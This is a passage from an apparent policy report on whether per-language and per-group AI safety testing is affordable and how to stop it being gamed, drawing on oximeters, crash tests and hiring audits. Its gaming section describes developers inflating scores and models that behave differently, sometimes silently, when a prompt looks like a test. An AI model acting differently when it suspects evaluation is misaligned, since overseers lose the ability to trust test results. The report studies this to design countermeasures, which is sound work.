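Supporters of binding rules do not want to leave testing and disclosure to developers' discretion. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and other organisations called for enforceable government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations. They argued that under voluntary transparency, companies disclose only what they choose to. The letter is about catastrophic risk, and the organisations did not ask for tests by language or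 user group. Their argument about voluntary disclosure still applies to such tests, and the uneven system cards support it. Users who get worse answers in Igbo cannot easily discover this, so market pressure is unlikely to make companies test for it and publish the results.

The history of oximeters supports requiring separate results for each group more than it supports requiring a long list of groups. Nearly all the post-2013 submissions that FDA read gave the volunteers' skin categories, but the bias still went uncorrected. A law that only required AI developers to test more languages could have the same outcome if they reported a single average. Requiring separate results for each language would leave developers free to update their tests, and would let a regulator question them when one language did much worse than the rest. New York City already requires published results by sex and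 by race or ethnicity for hiring algorithms.

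## Calculating whether group coverage of a frontier model is feasible

The cost of reporting an AI model's results by group depends mainly on how many combinations of groups and conditions a rule names, and on how much of the work people have to do by hand. Take an ambitious rule for safeguard tests that covers:

- 20 languages
- 4 age bands
- 5 levels of literacy or dialect
- 10 hazard areas, such as self-harm or help with weapons
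- 3 product settings, such as a chat app, the bare programming interface and an agent with tools

Multiplied together, these make 12,000 combinations. To estimate a failure rate to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 385 independent test items in each one:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384.2

The 0.5 stands for a failure rate of 50%, which takes the most items to estimate. At a rate near 15%, 196 items would be enough. With 385 items in every combination, the test needs 4.62 million responses. Even academics could collect that many, at least with small models. Wan and Wang (2026) collected 2.6 million responses in *M³-Test*, a university study of four models that answer questions about pictures.

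### Paying for 4.6 million answers

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that in English averages a little less than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. If a prompt takes 500 tokens and the answer 1,000, each response costs 4.4 cents. A cheaper model can grade the answers. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, so it costs 0.6 cents to read 2,000 tokens of question, answer and marking scheme and write a 200-token verdict. At 5 cents per graded answer, the whole test costs about $231,000, and less for a developer that runs its own model at cost.

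The cost rises to $1.9 million if the model writes ten times as much, for instance because it reasons at length before answering. Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, cost far more. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, reports spending $3,272 to test Claude Fable 5 and $44 to test DeepSeek V4 Flash. The Fable figure is about $8 per task. At that price, 4.62 million tasks would cost $37 million.

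### Experts and translators

Human grading is much more expensive. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to assess AI output, advertises average pay of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). If an expert needs five minutes per answer, grading all 4.62 million answers would take 385,000 hours and cost $33 million, about 1,200 times as much as the automated grader. Fortune found listings from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Five minutes may be too little, since experts in *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional work, took over an hour to grade each comparison.

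Whether an automated grader is good enough depends on the task. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional reasoning, two of the three AI graders matched experts about as closely as a second expert did. Medical studies are less encouraging. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found that AI graders generally picked the same best tool as specialists but ranked the others differently, and that GPT-5.5 tended to favour its own answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five AI graders with clinicians. Even the best grader reproduced human ratings on only some of the eleven criteria.

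A sensible compromise is to let software grade every answer and have experts check a random sample in each language. At 385 answers per language, the experts would grade 7,700 answers in about 640 hours, for $55,000. Their checks would show in which languages the software is unreliable, as the safety institutes' grader was in Japanese.

Preparing the questions also takes time and money. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts a medical test for Japan. The plan allowed one physician 30 minutes to create each of the 80 cases and two others 15 minutes each to review it. The total was about 80 physician-hours and 860,000 yen. Software then made more than 110,000 judgements on 18 models' answers, at roughly 7,300 an hour on a single graphics processor.

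The ambitious rule would need 3,850 questions (385 for each hazard area) in every language. Adapting them from English into 19 other languages, at an hour per question in each language, would take about 73,000 hours and cost $6.3 million at Mercor's average rate. That is 27 times the cost of using software to run and grade the test. Questions about everyday hazards may need less care than medical ones, and testers can spread the cost by using the same set on many models. Machine translation would be cheaper, but it needs checking and keeps the cultural assumptions of the original.

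### Covering every pair

Software engineers face the same multiplication when a program has many settings, and they rarely test every combination. In pairwise testing, they choose a smaller set of tests in which every value of each setting appears at least once with every value of every other setting. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the American standards institute NIST, gives the example of a program that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Testing low pressure and high volume separately could miss the fault, but a test that includes both will find it.

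The AI rule requires at least 200 combinations, because each of the 20 languages must be paired with each of the 10 hazard areas. Rotating the other three attributes through those 200 combinations covers all the remaining pairs. Adding a sixth attribute with five values, such as types of disability, would raise the full count from 12,000 to 60,000 but leave the pairwise minimum at 200.

Testers can also cover every set of three or four values. The table gives the minimum number of combinations, with 385 items in each and 5 cents per graded answer. The last column shows the share of failures that Kuhn and colleagues' data suggest such tests would find, across six types of software from medical devices to web browsers.

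| Values covered together | Combinations needed, at least | Responses | Cost | Software failures triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 7,700 | $385 | 17–68% |
| Two | 200 | 77,000 | $3,850 | 53–97% |
| Three | 1,000 | 385,000 | $19,250 | 74–99% |
| Four | 4,000 | 1.54 million | $77,000 | 89–100% |
| All five | 12,000 | 4.62 million | $231,000 | 96–100% |

Testing pairs of values caught 97% of the failures in medical devices, but only 62% in network security software and 53% in an aircraft collision-avoidance program that researchers had planted with errors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends testing sets of four to six values when strong assurance is needed.

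A pairwise rule for oximeters would have required volunteers with both dark skin and weak blood flow, the combination that produced large errors in the laboratory.

However, the software percentages may not carry over to AI models. An ordinary bug usually appears every time its conditions are met, so one test per combination is enough. A model may fail on only some questions in a combination, and the failure may depend on the wording. A pairwise design also makes bad results hard to interpret. If it tests the self-harm questions in Yoruba only with teenage users and the bare interface, a high failure rate could come from any of those conditions, and the tester would need follow-up tests to find out which.

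Wan and Wang's experiment gives some idea of how much pairwise testing misses in AI. They altered pictures in five ways (such as blurring) and questions in five ways (such as typing errors), each at four strengths. This gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. For each of two Qwen models, they selected the questions that the model answered correctly in their original form and after each of the 40 single changes. The models failed between 26% and 29% of these questions under at least one combination, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests.

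With 25 extra tests per question, pairwise designs found 53% and 57% of the affected questions for the two models. Testing the strongest alterations first found 65% and 68%. Ordering the tests by where other models had failed found about 80%. A regulator could use results from earlier models to decide which combinations to test first.

Those figures need some caution because a question counted as affected if just one of its 400 combinations failed. About 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers repeated the tests, so most were real. But the models were far smaller than frontier models, and results from blurred pictures may not apply to groups of users.

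### Rare failures

A margin of 5 points is adequate for comparing exam scores but useless for safeguards that fail 1% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one, a tester needs about 2,300 items per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

Covering 20 languages would therefore take about 46,000 responses and cost $2,300. Covering all 12,000 combinations would take nearly 28 million responses and cost $1.4 million. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about ten times as many items.

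A run of tests with no failures only sets an upper limit on a model's failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 1% still has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests in a row (0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 tests without a failure rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and ruling out rates above 0.01% takes 30,000.

All these numbers hold only if the items are independent, so 300 rewordings of 15 requests do not count as 300 tests. The human check of the grader is also weaker when failures are rare. If 1% of answers fail, experts reviewing 385 answers would expect to find about four real failures, too few to establish how often the grader misses one.

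### Tests that need human participants

Some risks depend on what people manage to do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners carry out the steps for producing a virus. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions held over eight weeks, for a total of more than 22,000 participant hours.

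Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The difference was not significant, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. However, the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

Dividing the 153 participants into ten groups would put about 15 people in each, with seven or eight using AI. Only nine people completed the tasks, so the average group would contain fewer than one success. Hong and colleagues looked for differences by traits such as prior experience, but only on the cell-culture task, because too few people succeeded at the others. They recruited around Boston, and 81% of their participants were undergraduates. They also required good English, so the trial provides almost no evidence about speakers of other languages.

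Detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10% would take about 430 people with AI and 430 without. Repeating that for ten groups would require 8,600 participants and 1.3 million hours of their time, and developers would have replaced the models before the study ended.

Ordinary chatbot tests are much less demanding for volunteers. If 385 people in each of 20 languages spent half an hour with a model, the test would take 3,850 hours in total. A developer could run such a test occasionally, but not for every combination of age and literacy.

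### Groups that nobody listed

Testing groups separately can miss a failure where they overlap. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel et al., 2017) gives the example of a program that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the program accepts half of each race and half of each sex. Checking race or sex alone therefore shows no gap, even though the program rejects every Black woman.

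Kearns and colleagues therefore propose comparing a much larger collection of overlapping groups with the population as a whole. For each group, they multiply its share of the population (α) by the gap between its result and the overall result (β), and require that

α × β ≤ γ

where γ is a limit that the tester chooses. With γ at 0.01, a group that makes up half of all users may differ by at most 2 points, while one that makes up 2% may differ by 50 points. A group below 1% can never fail the test. Kearns and colleagues allow this because a sample drawn from the whole population has too few members of small groups to measure their results well. An AI tester can simply write more prompts in Igbo, so a rule for AI need not copy this allowance.

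In Kearns and colleagues' framework, the amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of attributes. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion combinations, but the sample has to be only about six times as large as for five attributes. Searching the combinations is harder. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfair group is equivalent to a known machine learning problem, that of finding a rule that predicts the program's decisions from people's attributes better than a simple baseline does. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can solve this problem in every case, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes.

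In practice, ordinary learning methods can often find the groups that an algorithm treats unfairly. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search a real dataset with 18 protected attributes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) likewise describes such searches as workable. It also cites later experiments in which common fairness methods often satisfied the test for each attribute alone but left substantial gaps for groups defined by several attributes together.

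Under the five-attribute rule, a tester can fix or ignore each attribute, which gives 21 × 5 × 6 × 11 × 4 = 27,720 overlapping groups, including the one that contains everybody. A laptop can easily check them all. The practical difficulty is false alarms. If a model has no gaps and the tester checks the 12,000 full combinations at the usual 5% level, about 600 will look different by chance. Retesting those 600 with new questions would cost under $12,000 and eliminate about 570 of them.

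*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) deals with overlapping groups by correcting predicted probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. It is multicalibrated if this also holds, within a set tolerance, inside every group in a large collection. The paper's method finds a group whose predictions are too high or too low, corrects them, and repeats until no group is off by more than the tolerance.

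In the paper's analysis, the upper bound on the data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 20 groups to 27,720 multiplies the bound by about 3.4. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45, and halving the size of the smallest group covered multiplies it by 2.8. Greater precision therefore raises the bound much more than a longer list of groups does. Correcting the predictions reduces overall accuracy little or not at all, which counters the objection that fairness to many groups must make a system worse for everyone else.

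Multicalibration applies only to systems that output probabilities, so it doesn't directly apply to a chatbot's written answers. It could apply to other parts of the product, such as software that estimates the probability that a request is dangerous or that a user is under 18. If the age predictor is well calibrated for English but overestimates age in Hindi, Hindi-speaking teenagers will more often miss the protections meant for them.

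### Choosing and measuring the groups

Oximeter researchers had a physical reason to measure skin tone. AI testers have a similar reason to include languages with little training text, and laws on catastrophic risk already identify some hazard areas. The group boundaries for age, dialect and literacy are less obvious. A rule could name a few groups for which every developer must report results, and require developers to search for other groups and confirm any they find with new questions.

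Language, hazard area and product setting are easy to establish because testers choose them when they set up the test. Testers can also write prompts in a dialect, or in the style of someone who reads poorly, without collecting any user's personal data. But to find out how well such prompts represent real users, someone has to compare them with real conversations, which requires the developer to know who the users were.

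Anthropic keeps conversations with its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but conversation logs rarely include the user's ethnicity or level of education. A developer could ask users, who may refuse, or infer these traits from their writing. Inferring them creates sensitive data that users never supplied, and the inferences are often wrong. If software sorts users into two equally large groups with 80% accuracy, a real gap of 10 points between the groups will appear to be 6, and detecting it will take almost three times as many people.

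Detailed groups also make people easier to identify. A million conversations spread over 12,000 combinations average only 83 each, and some combinations might contain a single person. The European limits on processing ethnic data would also apply. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that treating people differently because of a sensitive trait can be illegal in some contexts, which limits what a developer may do about a gap it finds. Using paid volunteers who consent to share their details, as oximeter studies do, avoids many of these problems, but the developer would again have to pay to recruit people.

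### The burden on small developers

Almost any company can afford tests with short answers, but agent tests cost more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. Repeating those runs in 20 languages would cost about $16,000, and repeating them for the 200 combinations of a pairwise design would cost about $160,000. The most expensive models cost far more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single run of one software benchmark exceeded $2,200 for one model, and developers may need dozens of runs while they improve a product. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of agents, left one model out of a benchmark because testing it would have cost about $20,000.

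*The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that such costs strain small academic groups and have shifted testing towards private firms with more capital. That shift would also leave fewer outsiders able to check a developer's results for each group.

Most rules for frontier models apply only to large developers, so the cost would fall mainly on companies that can afford it. A start-up that builds a product on a frontier model could reuse the developer's results for each language and test only what it has added, such as its own instructions and filters. Governments could reduce the largest fixed cost by paying once for good questions in each language and sharing them with all developers. But a fixed charge for audits or paperwork would still be hardest on small companies, and the token prices used here do not include it.

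### What is cheap, costly or out of reach

The table sorts the main options, using the prices and assumptions above.

| Coverage | What it takes | Cost | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each language separately, within 5 points | 7,700 graded answers | $385 | Cheap |
| Telling 1% from 2% failures in each language | 46,000 graded answers | $2,300 | Cheap |
| Every pair of values | 77,000 graded answers | $3,850 | Cheap |
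| Human check of the grader in each language | 640 expert hours | $55,000 | Affordable |
| Every combination, short answers | 4.6 million graded answers | $231,000 | Affordable for a frontier developer |
| Carefully adapted questions in 19 languages | 73,000 expert hours | $6.3 million | Costly, but shareable |
| Expert grading of every answer | 385,000 expert hours | $33 million | Out of reach as a routine test |
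| Agent tasks in every combination | 4.6 million tasks | $37 million | Out of reach as a routine test |
| Laboratory trials with ten groups | 8,600 participants | 1.3 million hours of their time | Out of reach |

Computing costs are therefore a poor reason for a frontier developer to publish only an average across languages. Preparing good questions costs more, but developers that already publish such averages have the questions and answers and need only report the results by language. A workable rule would require results for each language and a pairwise test across the other attributes, with larger samples and human graders wherever the first results look poor. For dangers that only a trial with human participants can measure, regulators will have to accept evidence from a few groups and admit that it may not hold for the rest.

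## Evidence on gaming: how makers respond to compulsory tests

When a rule names languages or groups in advance, developers know where to concentrate their effort. They might improve the product for those users, improve only the parts that the test measures, or change the result without changing the product. Car safety, face analysis and hiring software offer natural experiments in how makers respond when a test or published audit covers only some things.

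### Crash tests on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, introduced its small overlap test in 2012. In the test, a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, as if one front corner had struck a tree. About 10% of the first vehicles tested earned the top rating, "good", while 40% earned the lowest, "poor". No law requires carmakers to pass, but IIHS has counted the result towards its safety awards since 2013. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

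At first IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, because not every car has a passenger. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side tests of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. One performed at the level of a good rating, three at acceptable, two at marginal and one at poor. In the poor one, a Toyota RAV4, the maximum intrusion into the cabin was 13 inches greater than on the driver's side.

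An inspector could not have found most of these differences by eye. Only two of the seven vehicles looked asymmetrical with the bumper covers off, and the Subaru Forester, which looked the same on both sides, would still have earned only a marginal rating.

The engineers also ran an older test, which uses 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of two of these SUVs. Countries with right-hand-drive cars run that test on the opposite side from the United States, so carmakers already had a reason to protect both seats. Both SUVs, one of which was the RAV4, did well. Two cars are a small sample, but the RAV4's results suggest that its maker could protect a passenger and had done so where somebody tested for it. Carmakers that fixed the driver's side first were not cheating, because IIHS had encouraged them to do so if it meant improving more vehicles sooner.

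IIHS said in 2016 that it might start rating the passenger's side, and it began doing so in 2017. The table's 2017 results come from IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). The two rounds from 2018 come from AutoTrader.ca's *IIHS puts eight midsize SUVs to passenger side test* (2018) and Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*.

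| Round of passenger-side tests | Vehicles | Rated good |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, before official ratings | 7 small SUVs | 1 |
| 2017, first official ratings | 13 midsize cars | 10 |
| 2018 | 8 midsize SUVs | 3 |
| 2018 | 7 small SUVs | 5 |

The fairest comparison is between the two groups of small SUVs, which went from one good rating in seven to five in seven. By 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides, according to its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

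Carmakers had tuned their vehicles to the test, and this seems to have saved lives. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that in real frontal crashes, drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. The figure covers all frontal crashes, so the benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger. For the side-impact test, *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 70% less likely to die in left-side crashes than drivers of vehicles rated poor. Careful drivers may prefer safer cars, which would exaggerate both figures, but that is unlikely to account for a difference as large as 70%.

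The 40% test had no dummy in the back seat until 2022. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) covers 15 small SUVs, all rated good in the original version. When engineers put a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old, behind the driver, only two SUVs kept a good rating and nine fell to poor. In vehicles from model year 2007 onwards, a belted person in the back has a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than one in the front.

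That gap opened largely because carmakers had added airbags and better seat belts in the front, and it could grow without rear passengers becoming less safe. A limit on the gap between groups would count this kind of progress as a failure, so it works best alongside a minimum standard for every group.

### Face-analysis firms that an audit named

In the 2018 Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* lists the suppliers as IBM, Microsoft and Face++, which belongs to the Chinese company Megvii. The test set had 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The highest error rate for any product was 34.7% on darker-skinned women and 0.8% on lighter-skinned men.

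In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two firms, Amazon and Kairos. All three original firms had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for that group was 31.37%, compared with 8.66% overall, and Kairos's was 22.50%, compared with 6.60% overall. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the photographs but accounted for roughly three-quarters of Amazon's errors.

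Publicity is a plausible reason for the difference between the two sets of firms, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The first round did not include Amazon or Kairos, so they may also have improved. The second round reused the first round's photographs, and a firm could have tuned its software to them.

A later government test used different images and a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, examined 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. Rates were generally high for East Asian faces, but they were low in several algorithms from Chinese developers. Some developers' algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches between groups when searching a database. Large gaps were therefore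 still common across the industry after Gender Shades, though some developers had avoided them. Because the task was different, the NIST results can't show whether the three named firms' gains were specific to the original photographs.

### Hiring audits that employers rarely posted

New York City's Local Law 144 is closer to a coverage requirement for AI. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants have had to hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the share of applicants selected from each group by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together, and then an impact ratio:

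impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not require any particular value.

Five months after New York City's law on auditing hiring algorithms took effect, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Uptake of FDA's 2013 oximeter guidance also appeared low in public summaries, but that guidance, unlike the law, was voluntary.

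The law gives employers wide discretion over whether it applies to them. A tool is covered only if its output replaces or outweighs human judgement, so two companies with the same software can reach opposite conclusions depending on how they describe their hiring process. An employer without a posted audit might be breaking the law or might not use such a tool. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation *Null Compliance* calls "null compliance".

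Posting an audit also carries a legal risk, because a poor result could invite a discrimination case that costs more than the fines. One violation a day for a year would bring at most $547,500 in fines. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that 25 companies had posted audits and that two later took them down.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, while an earlier count had found 96% of individual ratios above that level. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If each audit had 20 ratios, and each ratio had a 4% chance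 of being low, 56% of audits would have at least one low ratio.

The law also lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In practice, this often excluded Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and American Indian applicants from the reported ratios. A percentage is a poor statistical cut-off. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is enough to estimate a selection rate to within about 2 points. With 500 applicants, the auditor would have to report on a group of 10, whose selection rate can be estimated only to within about 31 points.

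Enforcement was also weak. City officials reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the right department.

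The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it accepted most of the recommendations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out bias audits for employers, reports that the city declined to look for violations beyond those that people complain about. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so complaints reveal violations no better than incident reports revealed oximeter bias. The department has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

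### How developers can raise an AI score

Tuning a car to a crash test usually makes the car safer, because the manufacturer has to protect the dummy in a real collision. An AI developer has more ways to raise a score without helping users. A model can learn the answers to particular questions, and a developer can try dozens of versions at little cost.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some developers tested many private versions of their models and published only the best version's score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could submit private versions.

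Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every developer can do it. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. Developers normally try several versions, and some really are better than others. The inflation comes from publishing the same score that the developer used to choose the winner. Publishing the score from a second test of the winner, with new questions or new votes, would remove it.

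A manufacturer of one of the 18 oximeters whose results depended on the choice of volunteers could do something similar by repeating its study. In the earlier calculation, a device with a 2-point gap had a 26% chance of passing under FDA's 2023 proposal. With three attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to 59%. Under the 2025 draft, with 38 people per group, the same device would have less than a 10% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

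Developers can also train on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues estimated that extra training data from the leaderboard could raise a model's result on the same kind of prompts by up to 112%. Some of that gain may be real improvement, since the prompts come from real people, but it may not carry over to other kinds of prompts.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Anthropic models in *Teaching Claude Why*. When they trained a model on cases like those in a test of its behaviour, its score on that test improved but its results in separate audits did not. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which resembled the test less, generalised better. A regulator who saw only the test score could not have told the two kinds of training apart. The same could happen with a rule on languages if a developer trained a model on safety prompts translated into Yoruba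 instead of improving its Yoruba in general.

Some models also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, for example because it describes an implausible situation. This can distort results even if nobody intends it. If translated prompts look more artificial than prompts by native speakers, a model may recognise the test more often in some languages than in others, and part of any gap between languages would come from the test itself. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using realistic prompts and by checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test. Neither method fully solves the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

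### Countermeasures for each part of a rule

Each part of a coverage requirement gives makers a different opportunity.

| Part of the rule | How a maker could game it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups | Tune the product to the listed groups | Hidden test items and random draws of groups |
| How many people | Fill the places with easy members of each group | Selection by an outsider and analysis of everyone enrolled |
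| Who belongs | Redefine the group or the product | A definition or measurement that the maker does not control |
| Group results | Publish only the best results | Registration in advance and a public archive |
| Permitted gap | Lobby for a wide limit | A limit based on harm, with planned reductions |

Fairly good evidence supports the use of hidden test items. NIST runs face recognition algorithms itself, on images that developers cannot see and so cannot tune their software to. For language models, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match a popular public test in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Hidden items therefore reveal some inflated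 scores without penalising models that have the skill.

But secret questions in a listed language don't help speakers of an unlisted one. A regulator could also require tests in randomly chosen languages. Suppose a rule lists 20 languages and an outside tester secretly draws five more from another 80 that the product supports. If the developer has neglected 40 of those 80, there is a 97% chance that the draw will include at least one neglected language. If the developer has neglected 16, the chance is 68%.

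There is less evidence for random draws than for hidden questions. The closest parallel is from 2016, when IIHS research tested passenger-side protection, which carmakers had not been preparing for, and found a large gap between it and driver-side protection. However, carmakers then improved passenger-side protection because IIHS announced that it might start rating it. Complete secrecy about which languages could be tested would lose this benefit, but publishing the full list of eligible languages without revealing the next draw would keep some of it.

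Easy members are harder to exclude when the maker or its auditor chooses the data. In Local Law 144 audits, auditors may use invented "test data" if there are too few real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that took its scores from a random-number function, which would favour no group even if the real tool did. AI developers that test with simulated users face a milder version of this problem.

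People can also drop out of the analysis. Gerchick and colleagues report that 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, whom the auditors then left out. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group might really have had. With n known applicants from the group, s of them selected, and x applicants of unknown background, the limits are

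s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 known applicants from one group, and the most-selected group had a rate of 50%, giving a published ratio of 0.9. If 40 more applicants did not give their background, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.21, depending on how many of them belonged to the first group and were selected. In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under an extreme assumption about the missing applicants. The share fell to 28% if those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest. Including applicants of unknown background in the count stops an auditor from presenting 0.9 as a firm result, although it does not recover the missing information.

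Redefinition weakened Local Law 144 the most, because an employer could avoid every other requirement by deciding that its tool was out of scope. An AI developer could similarly remove Igbo from its list of supported languages while Igbo speakers kept using the model. A regulator could prevent this by basing the list on use, such as by including every language above a set number of users. For oximeters, measuring skin tone with an instrument limits how loosely a laboratory can interpret "dark". No such instrument exists for dialect or literacy, so rules on groups defined by them will remain easier to interpret loosely.

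Selective reporting is easiest when nobody keeps a complete record. Some employers and auditors in New York posted each year's audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive. There is some evidence from medicine for also requiring researchers to register a study before they run it. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large American heart trials published before and after 2000, around when researchers had to start registering their main outcome in advance. A significant benefit appeared in 17 of the 30 earlier trials but only 2 of the 25 later ones. Better standard treatment may explain part of the fall, but registration also made it harder to pick a flattering outcome afterwards. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would register the model version and the test beforehand, then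 report every run.

Outside testers help with most of these problems if they are competent and independent. The state auditors made 17 findings and the city made one, which shows how much depends on who does the checking. Independence is uncertain when the company under review pays for the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" various standards, but they could not find a published audit in which it had failed a tool. It is cheaper to have the maker run the test and an outsider repeat a sample. IIHS accepts carmakers' own video and data for some passenger-side ratings and runs occasional audit tests.

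Industry can press regulators over the permitted gap before any test takes place. Research cited by Gerchick and colleagues found that industry lobbying influenced how Local Law 144 defined the tools it covers, and contributed to the omission of disability, pregnancy and age. The final law sets no limit on the impact ratio. A regulator can defend a limit based on harm with evidence about patients or users, whereas a limit based on current technology relies heavily on what manufacturers report they can achieve.

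Planned reductions are a compromise, because makers get time to improve but cannot keep a lenient limit for good. IIHS does this with its awards. In 2025, an acceptable result for the back seat was enough for the lower award, but for 2026 a car needs a good one. Even with this and other tougher conditions, 63 vehicles had qualified at the time of the announcement, up from 48 at the same point a year earlier, according to IIHS (2026). IIHS also replaced its side-impact test with a harder one. Only one of the first 20 small SUVs earned a good rating in the new test, according to IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test*. An AI regulator would need to make such changes far more often, because developers can saturate a new test within a year or two.

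## Evidence from deployment: what tested coverage still misses

A coverage requirement can fail even if every developer follows it honestly, because whoever writes it has to know in advance which groups and failures to test for. Tests on healthy volunteers with good circulation missed how weak blood flow affects oximeter readings on dark skin. AI systems in use have also failed in unexpected ways, some of which have little to do with who the user is.

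### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

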